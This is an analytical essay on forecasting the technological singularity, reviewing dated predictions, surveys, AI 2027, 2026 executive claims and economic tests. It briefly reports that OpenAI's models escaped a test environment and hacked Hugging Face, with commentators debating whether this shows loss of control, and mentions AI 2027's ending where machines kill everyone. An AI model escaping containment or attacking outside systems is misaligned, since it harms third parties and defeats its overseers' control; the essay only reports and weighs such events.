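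A forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction to a forecast. Suppose that a singularity within some period would have a 60 per cent chance if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 points in a published forecast cause enough resistance to lower the true chance by 5 points. If p is the published figure, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.5p. Publishing 60 per cent would lower the true chance to 30 per cent, but a forecaster who publishes 40 per cent is right, because the true chance is then also 40 per cent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, as long as the public's reaction doesn't jump. Jedlička expects such jumps and doubts that anyone can predict when they will happen. In a bank run there are two self-consistent forecasts, that everyone will withdraw and that nobody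 will, and a forecaster can't use mathematics to choose between them.

He gives no probability for a social singularity and no measure of how strong a reaction must be to count as one, so almost any later mixture of protest and progress would fit his own theory. He partly admits this weakness.

Stating the warning as a conditional avoids part of the difficulty. The warning "If governments do nothing, this will follow" isn't wrong when governments act and the harm never comes, which is why the IPCC's baseline scenarios assume no new policies. But if prevention succeeds, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so those who gave the warning look the same as those who raised a false alarm.

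### Testing a conditional before its condition holds

Some of the testing can start long before AI does all AI research. The most direct way is to test each step of the argument separately, in situations where that step's condition already holds. For example, a company could test today whether careful thought can replace computing power by giving some of its research teams half the usual computing power for a few months and measuring how much their progress slows.

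Another way to test the scenario is to look at what happens when its condition is only partly met. The growth model predicts how much faster progress should become with any increase in research labour, not only with full automation. If the exponent on labour is 0.47, as Chan and colleagues' figures imply when computing power is fixed, doubling the effective amount of research labour should make progress 39 per cent faster. If it is 0.2, as Anthropic's staff estimates imply, the gain should be 15 per cent. METR's margins of error are so wide that these predictions would be hard to tell apart after one doubling. After three, they would be about 2.7 and 1.5 times the original pace, far enough apart to tell roughly which was right. Whoever runs the test should write down the expected figure beforehand, because almost any result looks like support afterwards.

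Forecasters can also bet on conditionals. In a called-off bet, both sides get their money back if the condition isn't met. A question such as "if AI leads half of a company's research by the end of 2027, will its pace of progress double within a further year?" could have an answer by the end of 2028. Many such questions, with conditions set in the near future, would give forecasters a track record on conditional claims. But the answers wouldn't by themselves show that the condition causes the result. Companies that automate the most may also buy the most chips, and the chips could account for the faster progress.

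Signs that the condition is failing are just as useful. In 2007, Vinge listed symptoms of his Age of Failed Dreams that people can check. One was that writing software would remain the work of software engineers. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the symptom is largely absent at that company. This makes one way of missing the singularity less likely, but it is weak evidence that the later steps will follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend tying policy to signs, through commitments that take effect only when a test reveals a dangerous ability. Apart from the testing itself, such a commitment need not slow anyone down until then.

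Removing the last human step, which lifts the limit that Amdahl's law sets on speed, is the hardest part of the conditional to test early. Experience with machines that do 90 per cent of the work can't show what happens after that, but the law does predict the greatest possible speed-up at earlier stages, which is 2 times when machines do 50 per cent of the work, 5 times at 80 per cent and 10 times at 90 per cent. If a company's measured pace came close to each of those limits in turn, its staff would have good reason to take the conditional seriously while people were still doing a tenth of the work.

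## How dated forecasts of the singularity have fared

Most dated forecasts of the singularity are about when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive, because the forecasters expected the rest of the singularity to follow soon after.

### Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good gave at least four dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. In 1959, Good guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962, he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that would start an explosion in science, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In his best-known forecast, from 1965, he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. By 1970, he expected one in 1994, plus or minus ten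 years.

All those dates have passed without such a machine. "More probable than not" could mean 55 per cent, and a single miss is weak evidence against a 55 per cent estimate. The revisions are stronger evidence, because Good put the machine 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. The 1959 guess was conditional and can no longer come true. If engineers build the machine before 2059, the guess was wrong about the date, and otherwise its condition fails and it lapses. Good did better on the method, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

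Some famous failed forecasts from the same period are weaker evidence than they look. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald", which gives some reason to doubt its accuracy.

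Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which opinion was already divided. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said, correctly, more than 50.

The roboticist Hans Moravec also kept moving his date, but he explained why. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that in 1978 he thought a crash programme could reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years by linking millions of microprocessors. Later versions of his article gave twenty years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, or by 2028. In 1998, he again gave forty years, or 2038, but for a $1,000 computer. He suspected that his schedule was "too bold in the short run and too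 timid in the long run".

Moravec (1998) gave another date, the 2020s, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* It applied only to cheap hardware that could match the brain, though people often quote it as a forecast of human-level AI. He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. In the 1970s he had put the figure at about one trillion, a hundredth as much, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

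The hardware forecast has roughly come true. A graphics card that costs about $1,000 does tens of trillions of standard arithmetic operations a second, and more than 100 trillion at lower precision, although these aren't the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted. His economic forecast was less accurate. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to developing one artificial human when real people cost so much less. AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model, because they can run copies of it for millions of customers. Moravec had noticed the advantage of copying, but he still thought AI research would have to wait for cheaper machines.

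Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would be created, and wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because designers couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. That didn't happen, and computing kept getting cheaper. Vinge (2010) kept the same window. However, "surprised" isn't a probability, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting years, in which people might disagree about when the transition had begun. If that happens, reasonable people could score his forecast differently in 2031.

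Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Turing guessed in 1950 that by about 2000 machines would fool the judge 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Machines have therefore met Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he guessed. Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a much harder version by the end of 2029. In that version, three judges each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine must fool at least two of the judges.

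Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is harder to score. *The Singularity Is Near* describes a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and says that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a simpler claim, that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

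| Forecast | Latest date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Failed, though he claimed only better than even odds |
| Moravec: humanlike performance for $10,000 | 2028 | Open |
| Moravec: enough hardware for $1,000 | 2029 | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open under the rules of his bet |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open, with no stated probability |
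| Bostrom: superhuman AI | About 2033 | Open |
| Moravec: humanlike competence for $1,000 | 2038 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open, and partly too vague to score |

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked beyond famous forecasters to a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the middle of any range and the median of any group of experts. The resulting years often differed by fifty or more. About a third of the dated predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

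They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death, so the joke isn't true of most forecasters.

A spreadsheet error produced the paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. In 2016, Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the column Armstrong and Sotala had taken to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Several people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by type of forecaster.

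| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. People who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, so the short dates in the first row may reflect who chose the field rather than what they learned there. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this selection makes a group's median date about two decades earlier. It also guesses that dates in public statements are less than a decade earlier than those in surveys, because people are more likely to publish an exciting date. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of it comes from three groups: early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists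 from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the others. This is weak evidence against the others, because fifteen cases are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution. Long-range predictions also take longer to fail, and someone who said in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was naming a year between 2028 and 2037. The predicted dates contradict one another, so most of them must be badly wrong, but the study can't show which ones or whether their median is wrong as well.

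### Kurzweil's report card

Kurzweil made enough short-range predictions for others to check his record. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 127 of 147 as correct, or 86 per cent, including a dozen he called only essentially correct. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's chapter on 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group graded them through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers assess 105 predictions for 2019 in the same way. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

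| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | Not comparable |
| Nine direct volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from how graders divide up a text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for the prediction about local roads. Splitting can also lower his score, because one mistake may lead to several false statements. Much of the rest of the gap comes from vague words such as "typical" and "common". Kurzweil also had an interest in a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes businesses that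 rely on the credibility of his vision, including nine-day courses that cost $15,000 each.

Getting 30 or 40 per cent right may still be respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead, but no one has a baseline for comparison, because few of Kurzweil's rivals wrote down so many. His twenty-year predictions did clearly worse, particularly those about virtual reality, such as fully convincing simulated touch. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he did better on software than on hardware and biology. If that pattern continues, his date for the Turing test deserves more trust than his prediction of nanorobots in the brain.

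### AI 2027

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It includes a story and a model. In the story, a fictional company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, in one of which the machines kill everyone.

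The superhuman coder has an unusually exact definition. A company has one when it can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Many readers took the year in the title of AI 2027 as the forecast's central estimate. It was the single most likely year, which can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and about 2030 by late 2025. A new model in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than the first model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier after fast progress.

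The authors also graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the story had agents scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23. In the story, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, about 1.7 times the old pace, lies between the two, though it covers all kinds of progress and not only algorithmic progress.

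The most detailed criticism came from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. In one version of the model, each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. All the doublings together therefore take ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This happens whether the horizon starts at one minute or one hour, so the starting measurement barely affects the date. Titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the accelerating curve. An AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so in his view the curve must bend upwards at some point. He may be right, but this doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025, and the date depends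 on when it begins.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer a date, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some of them judged the argument that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half of those who answered gave the argument about even odds or better of being broadly correct: 12 per cent thought this quite likely, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. Opinion had hardly changed by the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

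The forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. The 2023 round asked some of its 2,778 respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast probability reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two dates ought to be close. The survey also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so both forecasts are conditional and leave out war and most of Chalmers's other defeaters.

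Researchers interviewed about AI have also interpreted the same question differently. AI Impacts quotes two who were asked about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson answered instead about a machine that could do about 80 per cent of human jobs. A short survey would have averaged their answers together.

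The forecasting website Metaculus deals with this by writing long definitions. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on school mathematics and learn an old video game. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass a two-hour test against hostile judges and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The second definition therefore depends partly on robotics, so a machine that made major scientific discoveries but couldn't control a robot wouldn't count. Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) reports that the site's forecast for general AI fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to about five in 2024. The passage of time accounts for only four of those 45 years, so most of the drop must have come from people changing their minds.

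### Errors of caution

Recent forecasts have often predicted specific AI achievements later than they happened. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but the actual figure was 50 per cent.

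In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with excellent records on political and economic questions. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters' good record in politics and economics evidently didn't carry over to AI. AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

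The record therefore doesn't support a single correction for every forecast. Adding twenty years would have improved Good's dates but made the superforecasters' estimate for the Olympiad worse. The early errors were mostly about a machine that could do everything, while the recent forecasts that proved too cautious were about tests with clear answers. A system can pass many such tests before it can replace a scientist. Excessive caution about tests is a good reason to widen a forecast towards earlier dates, but it doesn't show how long the remaining work will take. Forecasts of the broad event made in the same year have differed by fifty years or more, so a stated margin of two or three years is hard to take seriously unless the forecaster has a record to justify it.

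## Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun, and how to test them

During 2026, several technology executives stopped predicting the singularity and said that it had already begun.

In February 2025, Elon Musk said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", according to the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* In January 2026, Musk posted that people had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". He did not explain what he meant in any of these posts.

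Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe with his brother John, opened a speech on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", which counts from 1 January, according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). Stripe repeated the claim in a letter to its investors in August. Primack and Lawler (2026), who obtained the letter, report in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that Stripe meant a major turning point in long-term trends. Stripe conceded in the letter that the term was vague and perhaps overused, and pointed to a sharp rise in the creation of new companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*.

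Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more careful, saying in May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal for it, so he was not claiming that it had arrived.

ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity," on a podcast released on 25 July. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

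Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity "has now begun", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) contains the speech and an introduction in which he places the world in the "early stages".

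### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman's remark went further than his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. In the essay he wrote that "the takeoff has started", but he called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without people. The singularity in the essay is gentle because people get used to each advance before the next one comes, and daily life still looks normal.

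Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gentle singularity with Kurzweil's unmistakable break and notes that any new ability could count as another sign of Altman's version. His claim is hard to refute because a gentle singularity is consistent with both dramatic results and ordinary days.

The essay also said that humanity was "past the event horizon", which implies there is no way back. More than 1,100 researchers at AI companies evidently disagreed in July 2026, when they asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case they were needed.

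### The replies

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Business Insider that neither of them really believed the threshold had been reached. He cited Altman's statement a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Several of the other critics whom Shivam quotes also replied to Business Insider, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

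Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from their work. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also said that people might enter a singularity without noticing, just as someone falling into a black hole notices nothing at the horizon. If so, Altman couldn't have noticed the crossing. A physicist can calculate where the horizon lies from the black hole's mass, but the equivalent calculation for AI requires the returns ratio, which nobody has measured well enough.

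Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. In March he had said that human-level AI had effectively been achieved. The two statements are compatible, because a machine can match people without setting off runaway improvement.

Other replies were about control. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman because he thought the Hugging Face attack showed AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, answered that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. He thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals. But Good's loop could run on human instructions, and a model can escape from a test without being able to design a better model. The attack is therefore evidence about safety, but only weak evidence for or against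 the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Klainerman accepts that some programs already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. He compares this to attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals, in which researchers can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because chemists have to assemble a working system from nothing, whereas AI companies already have a working system that includes people. They can try to replace those people one step at a time, so Klainerman's warning applies best to the last of those steps.

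### How the meaning shifted

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "singularity." In Jeremy Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), Clark quotes Vinge as defining it as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. The definition in Vinge's 1993 paper is much stricter, requiring superhuman intellect and a future that existing models can't describe.

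News reports then changed the meaning of "singularity" again. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) explains Clark's use of the term as AI development outpacing human control. Yet TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* reports that Clark judged in the same lecture that AI was still under human control.

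| Sense of "singularity" | What it requires | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines far beyond people design ever better successors | Not met |
| Vinge | Superhuman minds make the future unforeseeable | Not met |
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines and multiply their intelligence | Not met |
| Clark | AI speeds up science until people struggle to follow | Partly met, in mathematics |
| Stripe | Long-term business trends change direction | Plausibly met |

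Mathematics comes closest to the older meanings of "singularity". On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them, so in this field machines are producing results faster than people can follow. But the manuscripts don't count as discoveries until someone has checked them. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, and that many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with computer-checkable proofs.

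Stripe's evidence is weaker. The company told Kahn that incorporations through its service had more than doubled. Across the United States, however, the number of one-person firms had risen by about 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger companies was nearly flat. Stripe's customers include most of the leading AI start-ups, so its figures overstate growth elsewhere. The internet or a tax reform could also cause a turning point in business, so a turning point alone would not show that a singularity had begun.

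None of the claims relies on enhanced humans. Altman's essay mentions fast brain-computer interfaces only as something that might exist by about 2035, and Musk treats merging with machines as something people will need to do in the future. Implants still only restore lost abilities, so if a singularity did begin in 2026, it began with thinking machines alone.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what a singularity should look like in economic statistics. For concreteness, he defined it as economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year.

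His model combines information, meaning computers and software, with conventional inputs such as labour. Information gets cheaper quickly, so the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, information comes to dominate the economy and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the slowest-improving inputs limit growth. The outcome also depends on consumers, because cheap information can transform growth only if they spend a rising share of their income on the goods that benefit from it.

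Nordhaus then checked for signs that should precede a singularity. Productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a rising share of national income, capital should grow ever faster relative to output, and information should make up more of the capital stock. Most of his tests were negative. Productivity growth had slowed, and consumers weren't shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. The shares of capital in income and of information in capital were rising, but so slowly that the threshold was roughly a century or more away.

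More recent American figures support much the same conclusion. Workers received about 54 per cent of business output in late 2025, down from about 63 per cent in 2000. The model predicts a fall, but at this rate labour's share would take another 150 years to reach zero, and causes other than computers can also reduce it. Output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, no faster than during the internet boom. These figures stop just before Stripe's starting date, so they can't rule out a break from these trends in 2026.

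Even in Clark's extreme scenario, growth would be well below Nordhaus's threshold, with US output rising from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion in four years, or about 9 per cent a year. Economic tests would also detect an explosion late, because AI companies would have to turn faster research into products, and other businesses would have to adopt them, before national output changed much. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence against Stripe's claim than against an explosion that has only just started inside a laboratory.

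### When the explosion date is a spread

In the random version of the loop that Li and colleagues study, each improvement multiplies software quality by 1 + h. The next improvement then arrives, on average, (1 + h)^e times as fast, where e is 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether the returns ratio is above 1, but there is now a range of possible dates for it instead of a single date.

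| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

The date of the explosion is harder to predict when progress comes from a few large improvements, because the variation in many small ones averages out. The relative uncertainty never shrinks, since after each improvement the same process repeats, only faster. If each improvement is a doubling, there is a 90 per cent chance that the time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the explosion, would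 have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so that government would already be too late to have a 95 per cent chance.

All of this assumes the returns ratio is known. When Li and colleagues use one published range for it instead, the chance of an explosion is 74 per cent. If one occurs, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years.

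A fixed delay in deployment prevents the explosion, much as a fixed generation time does in Ord's argument. If each improvement took three months to reach the automated researchers, growth would still become extraordinary, because the total number of doublings would eventually double about every 6.4 months. Software 16 times as good as at the start would be about 256 times as good six months later, and about 65,000 times as good six months after that. The delay might not prevent the explosion if some other kind of improvement took effect immediately.

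### How many improvements it takes to tell

Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating arrivals from steady ones. For small improvements, the number is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = e × ln(1 + h),

and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk of error. If each improvement is 1 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.00995, or 0.0039, and n is about 129. The exact answer is 130. By then, software is about 3.6 times as good as at the start, and an average of 6.6 months have passed. An observer who didn't know the starting pace in advance would probably need about 60 per cent more improvements, though that figure is unproven.

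Release dates could easily mislead a real observer. Shivam cites gaps of 444, 186 and 73 days between Anthropic's leading models. Each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.5, which is close to the pattern for tenfold improvements, but the test needs five waits and these are only three. If the pattern had continued, the next gap would have been about 30 days, whereas gaps in 2026 averaged about 60. Companies also choose release dates partly for marketing reasons, and a new model may be only slightly better than the old one.

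Li and colleagues warn that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

### Observations that would count

Anyone who says that the singularity has begun should say which meaning they intend and what would change their mind. These observations would help, though the exact thresholds are a matter of judgement:

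- METR finds that a leading company's pace has doubled again, while its computing power and staff have grown no faster than before. If the pace settles at about twice the old one, AI has given research a single boost and hasn't started an explosion.
- AI agents choose the research goals, design a successor model and train it without people rescuing the work, and outside testers find it better than its predecessor. Continued failure whenever people step back would count against Good's loop.
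- American output per hour grows by more than 5 per cent a year for several years. More new companies without faster productivity growth would count against an economic singularity.
- Experienced forecasters get worse at predicting AI and science a year ahead, even after correcting for past caution. If they get better, the future isn't becoming unforeseeable in Vinge's sense.
- Correct results pile up faster than experts can absorb them in several sciences. If mathematicians soon catch up with OpenAI's manuscripts, or find that many are wrong, Clark's case becomes weaker.
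- Healthy people with implants do intellectual work that no unenhanced person can do. This would be evidence for the other route to a singularity, but its absence doesn't count against claims about machines.
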